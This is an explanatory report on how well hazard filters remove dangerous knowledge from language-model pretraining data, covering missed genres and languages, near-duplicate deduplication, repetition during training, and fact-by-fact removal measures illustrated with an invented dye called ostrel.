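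Genres also differ in length, which matters when a filter flags only documents that contain at least two listed terms. Suppose people who write about dyeing use a listed term once every 200 words on average, whatever the genre, and the terms fall at random. A 5,000-word paper is almost certain to contain at least two. A 600-word news story has an 80% chance, and a 50-word forum post has about a 3% chance. The filter would miss nearly all the forum posts, even though they contain listed terms at the same rate as the papers.

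A classifier can do well outside the genre that dominates its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained one to recognize medical documents, a harmless stand-in for hazardous ones. About three quarters of the training documents were academic papers and the rest were web pages. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.922 on new documents from the same mix and 0.941 on web pages alone. These scores give little evidence of how well it would do on genres missing from its training data.

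Some evidence suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' filters treated genres differently, though it concerns harmless documents that the filters removed. The blocklist and the two-stage filter mostly agreed on academic papers and web pages, but they often disagreed on posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Most of the StackExchange posts they removed were probably false positives, such as one asking how to make .NET software harder to reverse-engineer. The published recall figures don't show whether misses varied by genre in the same way.

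Some informal copies disappear before a hazard filter runs, because developers often remove text that looks too different from a trusted source. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested two such quality filters on text that named people, using samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared the results by gender and origin. The filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 11% to 17% of the sentences, depending on the group, and the one modelled on pages that Reddit users had upvoted removed 33% to 45%. Copies of a fact on informal forums may therefore be rarer in a finished corpus than on the web.

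### Passing mentions

A fact can take up a single sentence in a document about something else. Documents in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus averaged about 1,220 tokens, so a 25-token sentence would make up about 2% of an average one. Their classifier accepts up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so it would usually score that sentence together with the rest of the document.

Passing mentions can be common. In the corpus of educational web pages used for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, about 77% of documents contained medical tokens, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged only 18% of documents, so at least 19% passed even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical. One page from the classifier's training data is about hydroponic farming but mentions that fresh vegetables can carry E. coli and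 salmonella.

A document can contain a medical token without stating a medical fact, so these figures overstate how many documents teach medicine. Still, a filter that tried to catch every medical fact by removing every document with a medical token would discard about 77% of the corpus.

A filter can also miss fragments of information scattered across many documents, and a model can learn from them collectively. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that the researchers deliberately removed pages that weren't in English and were surprised that the model could still translate a little French. The English pages contained French phrases, often with a translation beside them. One quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought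 it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025% of the text.

GPT-2's translations were poor. BLEU rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations, and GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, better than several systems designed to learn translation without translated examples, but far below the best one's 33.5.

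Ten megabytes of French is more than a million words, so the model had many chances to learn the common ones. A single fact mentioned once in passing would be much harder to learn. But Radford and colleagues tried to remove French by removing French pages, and the model still learned some from pages that a language filter had good reason to keep.

### Vocabulary

O'Brien and colleagues removed common biology terms from their blocklist by keeping a term only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers. The removed terms are often words someone would use to explain the subject to a beginner. The remaining terms include the names of laboratory kits, which rarely appear outside a paper's methods section.

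A filter can also miss copies that abbreviate or spell a term differently. The published sample of 100 terms includes "dulbecco's modified eagle medium", a common liquid for growing cells that laboratory workers usually call DMEM, and "in situ hybridisation", which Americans spell with a z. The full list may also contain the other forms, but only if they appeared in the papers and the language model that built the list extracted them.

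Whether a filter removes a sentence can depend a good deal on which word list it uses, even when the lists have the same purpose. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied two lists of offensive words to the same text. One removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences, depending on the group of people named, and the other removed between 0.4% and 0.9%. These figures measure removal, not recall, so the first list may have removed more sentences by mistake. The lists also targeted offensive language rather than technical knowledge.

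A classifier is more likely than a blocklist to catch paraphrases because it can use context. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of "virus", which can refer to biology or computer security depending on the words around it. But this helps only if the classifier runs on the whole corpus, not just on what a blocklist has flagged.

### Language

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text. This probably mattered little in pretraining, where the corpus was also English. In the later training stage, however, the two-stage filter removed an exercise in translating sentences into French, one of them about drought monitoring. The researchers suspected that translation exercises were causing false positives. A classifier with unreliable scores in French could also miss hazardous French text.

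An English blocklist fails more predictably. In other languages, it will miss most terms, but it can match those that stay the same, such as the Latin species names *Aedes albopictus* (a mosquito) and *Ixodes ricinus* (a tick), both in the published sample.

Even when only a small share of a fact's copies are in foreign languages, they can make up most of the copies a filter misses. Suppose a fact has 45 copies in English and five in other languages, and a filter catches 98% of the English ones but only 30% of the rest. On average, 0.9 English copies and 3.5 foreign ones survive, so about four in five survivors are in languages that an English-speaking reviewer might never check. This calculation does not address whether a model could use those copies to answer a question in English.

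### Carriers that don't count as misses

When a filter lets through a document that contains the fact, this counts as a miss only if someone labelled the document hazardous. Labellers will reasonably mark many passing mentions harmless, such as the one in the newspaper story about the wool festival.

Suppose a developer wants to remove 100 facts about dyeing. Labellers mark 1,000 documents as hazardous, ten for each fact. Another 600 documents each mention one of the facts in passing, and the labellers mark them harmless. The filter catches 98% of the first group and 10% of the second.

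| Documents that state one of the facts | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Labelled harmless | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| All carriers | 1,040 | 560 | 1,600 |

The filter's measured recall is 98%, but it has removed only 65% of the documents that contain the fact. The 560 surviving copies are 28 times as many as the 20 misses counted in the recall measurement.

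Precision adds to the problem because the 60 passing mentions that the filter removed count as false positives, even though each contained a fact the developer wanted removed. A filter that also caught the other 540 would have the same recall but lower precision, so a developer comparing the two filters on these measures would choose the one that leaves more copies in the data.

The number of facts that survive filtering depends on how the 600 passing mentions are distributed among them. If misses are independent, about 18 of the 100 facts would survive in the labelled documents alone. If each fact also has six passing mentions, the filter has a one-in-a-million chance of removing all six, so essentially all 100 survive. If the 600 mentions all concern the same ten facts, those ten survive along with about 16 of the other 90.

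A classifier trained on such labels can learn to make the same mistake, because its training data includes the newspaper story as an example of what to keep. A more capable classifier won't necessarily correct the error. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that a larger document classifier trained on labels from a smaller, weaker one performed worse than the smaller one.

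### Many facts or a few

Now suppose that the labels include every carrier, 100 facts have 100 carriers each, and a filter misses 200 of the 10,000 documents.

| What the filter misses | Facts with a surviving copy | Average copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts, with two for every fact | 100 | 2 |
| Documents at random | about 87 | 2.3 |
| Everything about two facts that people describe in plain words | 2 | 100 |

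When the filter misses a genre that covers every fact, more facts survive than the independent model predicts, because the misses are spread across facts more evenly than they would be by chance. When it misses everything about a topic, the result matches the extreme case of the correlated model, where the filter removes either all of a fact's carriers or none.

The forum example assumes that people discuss every fact on forums. If they discuss only 30, at most 30 can remain there after filtering. Hobbyists have a reason to mention that ostrel needs vinegar, but the wavelengths of light it absorbs may appear only in papers. Filters that do badly on informal writing will therefore tend to leave practical and popular knowledge in the data and remove most of what only specialists write down.

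Vocabulary and language can cause a filter to miss a few copies of many facts or many copies of a few facts. Some people avoid jargon whatever they write about, so a keyword filter could miss a copy of many different facts in their posts. But if a subject has no distinctive terms, the filter may miss nearly everything about it. A filter that works badly in Japanese might miss one copy each of thousands of facts from general textbooks, or hundreds of copies of a few facts about a craft practised mainly in Japan.

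A model that needs five copies to learn a fact would learn none of the 100 facts that remain in two forum posts each, but it could learn both of the facts that people describe in plain words.

The published totals for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist don't show which kinds of copies it tends to miss. The 194 misses might be the exam versions of 194 different papers, which would point to genre, or all four versions of about 48 papers, which would point to topic or vocabulary.

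## How do near-duplicates and deduplication change what a filter removes?

Web data is full of copies because crawlers save the same page year after year and news sites publish the same agency story under different headers. Documents with almost identical text form a near-duplicate cluster, and deduplication removes all but one or a few documents from each cluster.

Copies distort document recall because a page counts once for every copy in the data. Each copy is also another chance for a hazard filter to miss the page. Deduplication helps with both problems, but it leaves at least one copy from every cluster, and most methods don't detect paraphrases.

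### How programs find copies

The simplest deduplication method is exact hashing. A hash function converts a text of any length into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code and different texts almost never do, so a program can find exact copies by comparing codes. Adding a single comma to a page changes its code, so the program misses the match.

Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of how alike two texts are, usually Jaccard similarity. A deduplication program lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each document, then divides the number of runs the two documents share by the number of distinct runs in both combined. The sentence "ostrel holds fast in wool only if the dyer adds vinegar to the bath" contains ten five-word runs. If someone changes "only" to "just", five of the ten change. The two versions then share 5 runs out of 15, so their similarity is 0.33.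 One change matters much less in a long document, but changing one word in every 45 lowers the similarity to 0.8, around where deduplication programs start to miss copies.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they deduplicated the web pages used to train an open model. At one stage they had 12.8 billion documents, which make about 80 billion billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. They used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short signature, here 286 numbers. To get each number, the program applies a different hash function to all the runs in the document and keeps the lowest result. Two documents get the same number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity, because every run in their combined set is equally likely to produce the lowest result, and the numbers match only if a shared run produces it.

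A technique called locality-sensitive hashing then selects the pairs worth comparing. Ettinger and colleagues split each signature into 26 bands of 11 numbers and selected a pair if all 11 numbers matched in at least one band. For two documents with similarity s, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − s^11)^26

This comes to over 99.9% at a similarity of 0.9, 90% at 0.8, 40% at 0.7 and 1% at 0.5. They then calculated the actual similarity of the documents in all but the largest groups to remove false matches.

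Jaccard similarity is a poor way to detect a short text quoted inside a long one. If a 3,000-word blog post reproduces a 300-word recipe in full, the similarity is only about 0.1. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a different measure to find test questions that have leaked into the training data. The measure is the share of the question's 13-token runs that appear in the training document, so the surrounding text doesn't dilute the match. A developer could look for quotations from known hazardous documents in the same way.

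Suffix arrays also find repeated passages inside longer documents. A suffix array lists every position in a body of text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, which puts repeated passages next to each other. Ettinger and colleagues used one to remove repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. A single sentence that states a fact is usually too short to meet this threshold. But they also removed short stretches of unique text between repeated passages, so a sentence about ostrel in the middle of a standard page footer could be removed by accident.

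Unlike these methods, which compare wording, semantic deduplication compares meaning. A neural network converts each document into a list of numbers called an embedding. Documents on similar subjects get similar embeddings, and the program removes documents whose embeddings are closer together than a chosen threshold. This can catch a paraphrase of a whole article. But an embedding describes the whole document, so the newspaper story that mentions ostrel in passing will be closest to other stories about wool festivals. Two pages about ostrel could also have very similar embeddings even if only one mentions vinegar.

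Similar embeddings are weak evidence that two documents are copies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, looked for copies among 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. They used embeddings of the page images to suggest candidate pairs, then checked these by comparing the text and visual details. Of the 1,472 suggested pairs they judged by hand, only 403 (27%) were copies or filled-in versions of the same form.

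### How much of the web is copies

Ettinger and colleagues started deduplicating after simple rules had already removed most of the low-quality pages.

| Step | Documents before | Documents after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashing | 38.7 billion | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| MinHash | 12.8 billion | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Suffix arrays | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion | 1% |

Each percentage is a share of the documents that reached that step. MinHash removed 23% of the documents left after exact hashing, or only about 8% of the original 38.7 billion. An appendix gives 66% and 24% for the first two steps, but the document counts fit 67% and 23% better. The last step removed few whole documents but cut 14% of the text. Together, the three steps removed 75% of the documents.

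Most of the copies found were exact. Removing copies within each of the 104 web crawls eliminated 24% of the documents, and removing copies across crawls eliminated another 43%. A filter that always applies the same rule gives the same result for identical texts, so exact copies inflate recall, but only near-duplicates give the filter extra chances to make a mistake.

The 23% may understate how many near-duplicates there were. To make the work manageable, Ettinger and colleagues split the documents into 32 groups and ran MinHash on each separately. If they assigned documents to groups at random, two near-duplicates would end up in the same group only one time in 32. About 20 versions of a page with 30 near-duplicates would then remain, because the program would not compare versions in different groups.

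DCLM, the web collection that O'Brien and colleagues used for their filtering experiments, was also deduplicated in separate groups. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of the documents were still near-duplicates in a version built from a fairly small number of crawl files, and 83% were in a version built from 20 times as many. A developer who collects more web data may therefore get mostly more copies of the same pages, even after some deduplication. O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a version that another company had deduplicated again.

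Technical text seems to contain somewhat fewer near-duplicates than general text. Reflection first removed exact copies, which reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion, then sorted the remaining pages by subject and removed near-duplicates from each subject. Removing near-duplicates cut the general English text by 53%, the science and technology text by 42% and the mathematics text by 36%. Even in technical subjects, a filter that runs before deduplication would process many documents in more than one version.

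### Recall by document and by cluster

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 copies of one hazardous document and 100 other hazardous documents that appear once each. A filter catches all 1,000 copies and 60 of the others. Its document recall is 1,060 out of 1,100, or 96%. If the 1,000 copies are counted as one document, its recall is 61 out of 101, or 60%.

If the filter had missed the copied document instead, its document recall would be only 5%, but its cluster recall would still be 59%. Document recall depends heavily on whether the filter catches the most-copied pages. Measuring it on a random sample of hazardous documents has the same problem, because the copied pages will dominate the sample too.

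Deduplicating the corpus before measuring would lower this filter's recall from 96% to 60% without any change to the filter. A recall figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports whether the test set contained duplicates. Cluster recall should count a cluster of duplicates as caught only if the filter removes every copy.

Cluster recall doesn't measure how many facts the filter removed, since several clusters can state the same fact. But the number of clusters is a better guide than the number of documents to how many chances a fact has to survive. Suppose 100 documents state a fact, in ten clusters of ten near-duplicates. If the filter has 98% recall and its misses are independent, the fact has an 87% chance of surviving when the filter runs on all 100. If deduplication first leaves one document per cluster, the chance falls to 18%.

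If the filter always treats the copies in a cluster alike, the chance is 18% with or without deduplication, because the filter makes only ten separate decisions. Deduplication then reduces the number of copies that survive but not the number of facts that do.

### Copies in a classifier's training and test sets

Near-duplicates can also make a classifier look better than it is. If one copy of a page is in the classifier's training set and another is in its test set, the classifier may recognize the page without having learned the subject. If 35% of the hazardous documents in the test set have a copy in the training set, and the classifier catches 99% of those but only 90% of the rest, its measured recall is 93%. A pretraining corpus can be thousands of times larger than the classifier's training set, so most of its hazardous documents won't have a copy in that training set, and 90% is the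 more realistic estimate of the filter's recall.

The 35% comes from Larson and Leach, who found that 35.2% of the test pages in their collection had a copy or near-copy in the training set, counting different filled-in versions of the same form. The true figure is probably higher, because their method found only 83% of the matching pairs in their hand-checked sample. The rate varied from 2% for file folders and 4% for handwritten pages to 82% for specifications, which tend to follow a template. Laboratory protocols and recipes often follow templates too, so a test set of hazardous documents could also have many near-copies in the training set. However, Larson and Leach studied scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and the rate for web text could be quite different.

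Splitting the documents at random again doesn't solve the problem. The collection's validation set, a third portion kept for tuning models, overlapped with the training set at almost the same rate, 35.4%. If a random split puts 80% of the documents in the training set, even a pair of copies has a 32% chance of being divided between the training set and the rest, and a cluster of ten has an 89% chance.

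The solution is to find the clusters first and put each one entirely in either the training set or the test set. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they kept each paper together with its rewrites. This was sensible because the rewrites shared too little wording with the papers for MinHash to detect them.

### Filtering first or deduplicating first

Suppose a hazardous page has 30 near-identical copies, and a filter has a 98% chance of catching each one. If the filter runs first and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%. Deduplicating afterwards doesn't help, since it keeps one of the copies that got through. If deduplication runs first, only one copy reaches the filter, and the chance that it gets through is 2%.

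Near-duplicates are too similar to treat a filter's verdicts on them as independent. A paper full of blocklisted terms will still have plenty of them after someone changes its header, so the filter will catch nearly every version. Verdicts are more likely to differ between versions of a page close to the threshold. If the filter flags pages with at least two blocklisted terms and a page contains exactly two, a version that lacks one of them will pass.

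Deduplicating before filtering removes a cluster of hazardous near-duplicates at least as reliably as filtering first, provided that deduplication finds the whole cluster and keeps one copy. The filter then has to catch only the copy that was kept, whereas a filter that runs first has to catch every version to keep the content out of the corpus.

Most published pipelines already deduplicate before they run their classifiers. Ettinger and colleagues applied simple rules about length and repetition, then deduplicated, then ran classifiers that sorted pages by topic and quality. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with the same order, and reports that DCLM's has it too. Reflection removed exact copies and near-duplicates before applying its quality filters.

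Few of these steps resemble a hazard filter, since they mostly detect spam and bad writing. The closest removed documents containing sensitive personal information from a separate collection of academic PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues ran it after deduplication, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their hazard filter.

Computing time is one reason to deduplicate before filtering. Gowtham and colleagues timed two kinds of classifier on 100 billion tokens. A simple one based on short word sequences took 30 minutes, while a small BERT-type neural network, like O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, took 1,290 minutes. Running a model like that on Ettinger and colleagues' 38.7 billion documents would take about four times as long as running it on the 9.7 billion left after deduplication, if the documents were of similar length.

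### Which copy stays

When deduplication runs before the filter, what the filter removes depends on which copy deduplication keeps. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recent version of each near-duplicate. Reflection ranked the versions by source and quality and removed the lower-ranked ones. Neither rule accounts for how hazardous a version looks.

Suppose a hobby site publishes an 800-word recipe for dyeing wool with ostrel, which uses "mordant" and "chromophore" once each. Other sites repost it 28 times. Later, the author rewrites it for beginners and replaces both words with everyday ones. The two versions are still about 0.98 similar, so they belong to the same cluster. A blocklist that flags only documents with at least two listed terms would catch the 29 older copies but miss the rewrite. If deduplication ran first and kept the newest version, only the rewrite would remain, and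 the filter would remove nothing from the cluster.

Filtering first would also leave the new version in the data, but it would show that the page was nearly identical to 29 flagged documents. Deduplicating first discards that evidence before the filter runs.

Near-duplicates don't always state the same facts. Adding a 25-word sentence to a page of about 1,200 words lowers its similarity to the original by only 0.03. If that sentence contains the only mention of vinegar, whether the fact stays in the corpus depends on which version deduplication keeps, not on the filter.

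### Removing the whole cluster

A stricter approach is to filter every document before deduplicating and remove an entire cluster if the filter flags any member. In the ostrel example, this would remove the rewritten recipe along with the 29 older copies.

The table gives the chance that at least one copy survives under this approach and the two orders above, for a page with 30 copies and a filter with 98% recall. It uses the beta-binomial model described earlier for correlated misses.

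| Correlation between copies | Filter, then deduplicate | Deduplicate, then filter | Remove the cluster if any copy is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent verdicts) | 45% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 2% | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 1 (identical verdicts) | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Removing whole clusters helps most when the filter treats copies differently. If its decisions on copies have a correlation of 0.9, which may be more realistic for near-identical texts, removing clusters lowers the chance of survival only from 2% to 1.3%. It does nothing if every version avoids the terms the filter looks for.

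Removing a whole cluster when any copy is flagged can also remove far more harmless text. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and its errors are independent across copies, a harmless cluster of 30 copies has a 26% chance of being removed. If the filter treats all the copies the same way, the chance stays at 1%. If a blocklist as broad as O'Brien and colleagues' flagged 8% of harmless documents independently, 92% of harmless clusters of this size would be removed.

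The lost clusters would probably include some of the best text. Fang and colleagues trained a model only on documents with at least seven near-duplicates in the corpus, keeping one copy of each. It scored 45.8 on a set of 22 tasks, versus 44.4 for one trained on a random sample, which suggests that people copy useful pages more often.

Clusters can also contain documents that aren't very similar. Programs commonly build them by linking similar pairs, so if page A resembles B and B resembles C, all three can end up in one cluster even if A and C have little in common. A flag on A would then remove C too. Ettinger and colleagues' later check of the similarity between documents reduces this risk.

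A developer could limit these losses by removing a cluster only if the filter flags at least half its members. That would prevent nearly all the accidental removals in the 1% example and still remove the ostrel cluster, where the filter flags 29 of 30 copies. But it would fail to remove a cluster in which only one version uses the technical terms. A developer could also send clusters with mixed verdicts to a slower, more accurate classifier, since there should be far fewer such clusters than documents.

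None of this requires much new code. Ettinger and colleagues' software already labels each document with its cluster, so a developer could pass those labels to the hazard filter.

### Repeating what survives

Deduplication reduces the number of copies in the corpus, but the model may still train on the remaining ones many times. Developers often train for several epochs (passes over the same data). They also upsample documents they consider especially good by adding several copies back into the training data.

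Fang and colleagues compared a large collection of web text with a subset containing the 10% of its documents that a classifier rated highest. Training for ten epochs on the subset gave better results than training for one epoch on the full collection, even though the total amount of training text was the same. This worked only after they increased weight decay, a setting that discourages very large weights. Aggressive quality filtering followed by repetition is therefore a practical way to train a model, and it means that the model trains ten times on any hazardous document left in the subset.

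The effect can be large if a model needs several exposures to learn a fact. In the earlier example, the model needed five copies, and at least five of a fact's 100 carriers survived the filter only 5% of the time. If the model trains for five epochs, a single surviving copy provides five exposures, which raises the chance of sufficient exposure to 87%. This may overstate the risk, because it assumes that reading one document five times teaches as much as reading five different documents once.

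A small experiment in Fang and colleagues' appendix bears on that assumption. They selected documents with at least 21 near-duplicates, then trained one model on up to four versions of each document and another on a single version of each, repeated for four epochs. The first model scored 37.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, and the second scored 32.4%. Slightly different copies may therefore teach a model more than exact repeats do. If so, keeping several versions of each document gives a model a better chance of learning the facts in them. But this was only one pair of training runs, and Fang and colleagues say the difference needs more study.

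They also cite earlier work in which deduplication reduced memorization, a model's tendency to reproduce its training text word for word. Less memorization doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, because a model can know that ostrel needs vinegar without being able to recite any page containing that fact.

A hazard filter alone creates little need to repeat text. After removing 8.42% of the documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, a developer could make up for the lost text by using each remaining document about 1.09 times on average. Quality filters and the choice of sources lead to much more repetition. For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-rated 40% within each topic and repeated the highest-rated ones up to seven times. They also used their collection of scientific papers from arXiv about 2.4 times and a collection of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times. In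 Reflection's training data, science and technology text appeared 2.1 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for general English web pages.

Copies of a fact that survive the filter are therefore repeated more often when they are in well-written technical documents. If the filter misses a forum post about ostrel, the quality classifier may still remove it for poor quality, but a clear tutorial on natural dyes that the filter misses could appear seven times in training.

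## How can removal be measured fact by fact?

To find out how many facts a filter removed, someone has to list the facts, find the documents that state each one, and count how many of those documents remain. There are several ways to turn these counts into a percentage, and they can give very different impressions of the same filter.

### Four measures and a toy corpus

Suppose the list has m facts. Fact i has n_i carriers before filtering and s_i surviving copies afterwards.

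- Fact-level removal with no survivors allowed is the share of facts that have lost every copy: R(0) = (number of facts with s_i = 0) / m.
- Fact-level removal with up to t survivors allowed is R(t) = (number of facts with s_i ≤ t) / m.
- Recall averaged over facts is the sum of (1 − s_i/n_i) over all the facts, divided by m.
- Fact-level removal after merging near-duplicates is R*(t) = (number of facts with c_i ≤ t) / m, where c_i is the number of near-duplicate clusters that still contain a copy of fact i.

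In an invented corpus, 100 documents each state one of five facts about the dye ostrel. A filter misses five of them.

| Fact about ostrel | Carriers | Surviving copies | Recall for this fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds fast in wool only with vinegar | 60 | 2 | 96.7% |
| It comes from a root | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| It fades in sunlight | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| An iron pot turns it green | 6 | 1 | 83.3% |
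| It absorbs light at a certain wavelength | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Document recall is 95 out of 100, or 95%, and the average of the last column is 93%. Both are high, but R(0) is only 20%, because the wavelength is the only fact with no copies left. If all five misses had been documents about vinegar, document recall would still be 95%, but R(0) would be 80%.

The choice of t also affects the result, since R(1) is 80% in the table and R(2) is 100%. The right t depends on how many copies a model needs to learn a fact, which nobody knows precisely, so a developer should publish R(t) for several values of t.

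Merging near-duplicates never changes R(0), because a fact with a surviving copy also has a surviving cluster. It can raise R(t) for higher t. Three reposts of the same forum post count as three surviving copies but only one cluster, so the fact would pass at t = 1 only after merging.

An auditor can measure R(t) without labeling the documents that the filter removed, which document recall requires. The auditor only has to search the remaining documents and confirm that each fact had at least one carrier before filtering. Without that confirmation, the filter would get credit for removing facts that were never in the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues used only facts with at least ten matching sentences in their experiments with harmless facts, because a model can sometimes pick the right answer without knowing the fact. This can happen, for example, when one possible answer is common in the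 corpus and the others never appear. That minimum would be too high for auditing a hazard filter because it would exclude the rare facts, which a filter has the best chance of removing completely.

### Counting information in search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long had a similar problem. If each page counts separately, ten relevant pages that repeat the same thing score well, even though the reader learns nothing new from the other nine after reading the first.

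Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, proposed a measure called subtopic recall. For a topic with n subtopics, it is the share covered by at least one of the first K documents in the search results:

S-recall at K = |subtopics(d_1) ∪ … ∪ subtopics(d_K)| / n

They tested it on 20 topics and 210,158 *Financial Times* articles. Assessors had already read some of the articles and listed between 7 and 56 subtopics for each topic. A topic on the uses of robots had 35 subtopics, including spot-welding.

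The same formula can describe a filter, but only when applied to the documents the filter kept. In the ostrel corpus, the removed documents cover all five facts, so their subtopic recall is 100%, even though the kept documents still cover four of the five, or 80%. R(0) is always one minus the subtopic recall of the kept documents.

*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a way to score answers to questions such as "What is mold?" An assessor lists "information nuggets", facts that an answer clearly either contains or doesn't, and marks the vital ones. Recall is the share of vital nuggets in the answer, and repeating a nugget earns no extra credit. For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the three vital nuggets were his acting career, his accident, and his treatment. One answer contained the first two, so its recall was 2/3.

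Voorhees had two assessors judge each of 25 questions. Their judgments put the eight systems in almost the same order, with only two close competitors swapping places. The scores differed, however, with the best system getting 0.69 from one assessor and 0.76 from the other on a measure that combined recall and brevity. If filter audits behave the same way, comparing two filters on the same list should be more reliable than relying on either filter's percentage alone.

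Voorhees also pointed out that a system could get perfect recall by returning every document. R(0) shares this weakness with document recall, so a developer also needs to report how much harmless text the filter removed.

Researchers still use these methods. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls nuggets the standard way to evaluate long answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports on an annual contest for systems that search for documents and write answers from them. It gives each system one score for vital nuggets and another for coverage of the question's parts. The two scores can rank systems differently. One system scored 0.43 for vital nuggets and 0.67 for coverage, while another scored 0.41 and 0.70.

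A search with high document recall can also cover each facet of a topic well. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, simulated searches in which reviewers must find nearly every relevant document, as in a lawsuit. They used a classifier that keeps learning as reviewers label more documents. It reached high recall both overall and on each facet, which eased their concern that such a method might miss whole categories.

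This is some reassurance that a good classifier won't overlook an entire subject. But developers usually train a hazard filter once, without reviewers correcting it as it runs. And even high recall on every facet can leave most facts in place. In the ostrel corpus, the filter caught at least 83% of the documents about each fact, yet four of the five facts remained.

### Measures built to keep knowledge

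Some developers already measure how much knowledge their training data contains so that they can keep more of it. Their methods could be adapted to check whether a filter has removed knowledge.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs via High-Knowledge Data Selection*, compiled a pool of 5 million terms from Wikipedia and academic papers. They then searched each training text for these terms and calculated two quantities:

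- Knowledge density is the number of times the terms appear, divided by the text's length in tokens.
- Knowledge coverage is the number of different terms that appear, divided by the size of the pool.

A 1,000-token page that uses terms from the pool 40 times, 25 of them distinct, has a density of 0.04 and a coverage of 0.0005%. Duan and colleagues combined the two measures into a score and trained a small model on the highest-scoring texts. Across their benchmarks, it scored about 2.5 points higher on average than a model trained on randomly chosen texts.

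Coverage is closer to what a filter audit needs, because repeating a term doesn't increase it. But Duan and colleagues calculated it separately for each text. An auditor would need to use a pool of hazardous terms and combine the matches from all the surviving documents. Even then, as with co-occurrence, a page can contain the right terms without stating the fact. Matching terms is fast, though, so it could help find pages worth a closer look.

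*AFCS*, published by a team at Tencent in October 2026, measures coverage of whole facts. The team's software rewrites Wikipedia articles as training text, and they wanted to know how many of the original facts the new text still stated. They gave a language model, gpt-oss-120b, 600,000 pairs, each containing a fact and the text generated from the same article, and asked whether a reader could recover the exact claim from the text. Their method covered 85.1% of the facts, compared with 73.0% and 77.0% for two earlier methods. For articles with at least 100 facts, it covered 82.5%, compared with 61.2% and 66.5% for the earlier methods.

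This is the closest existing design to an audit of fact-level removal. If the judge checked surviving documents instead of rewritten articles, the share of facts found in none of them would be R(0). But an auditor would have to search the whole corpus for each fact, whereas the Tencent team knew which text to check.

The third example comes from *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report by a team at the Russian company Yandex. The team searched the web for pages that would help a model answer its test questions. After confirming that training on these pages improved the model's scores, they checked whether the pages were in their corpus. Of the useful pages among the top five search results, 35% were in the final corpus, filters had removed 24%, and 41% had never been in the raw data.

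An auditor of a hazard filter should make the same distinction between pages the filter removed and pages that were never in the raw data. At Yandex, 65% of the useful pages were missing, but the filters had removed only 24% of the total, or about 41% of those in the raw data. The team then rebuilt the selection process to keep about 95% of relevant documents. Both results are percentages of pages, so they don't show how many facts were missing, because a fact could disappear from all five top pages and still be on a sixth.

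No developer seems to have published a fact-by-fact count for a hazard filter. O'Brien and colleagues reported document recall and tests of the trained models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also evaluated its filters by testing trained models, and *Beyond Data Filtering* compared how well models predicted text about biology, related subjects and general topics. These tests are useful evidence of what a model learned, but a developer can't learn from them which facts still have copies in the corpus or where those copies are.

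### Writing the list

An auditor could combine existing methods in five steps: list the facts, retrieve documents that might state them, check whether each document does, merge duplicates, and count the documents that survived the filter. Mistakes can make the filter look better or worse than it was. Missing a surviving document makes it look better, unless the auditor finds other copies of the same fact, in which case the result doesn't change.

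The list should state each fact as a question with a short answer and divide procedures into steps. The source of the facts can bias the result. If the auditor takes them from the same papers the developer used to build a blocklist, the filter will tend to catch them easily, and removal will look better than it was. If experts write the list from memory, they may mostly think of well-known facts, which have many carriers and are harder to remove. Removal will then look worse than it was for hazardous facts as a whole.

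A list will also be incomplete. Two experts can estimate how much is missing by writing lists separately. If one lists 80 facts, the other lists 60, and 40 appear on both, then the second expert found half of the first expert's facts. If the lists are independent, the second expert's 60 facts are about half of all the facts, so the total is about 120. The combined list has 100, so about 20 are missing. However, experts with similar training will probably think of the same facts, which makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low.

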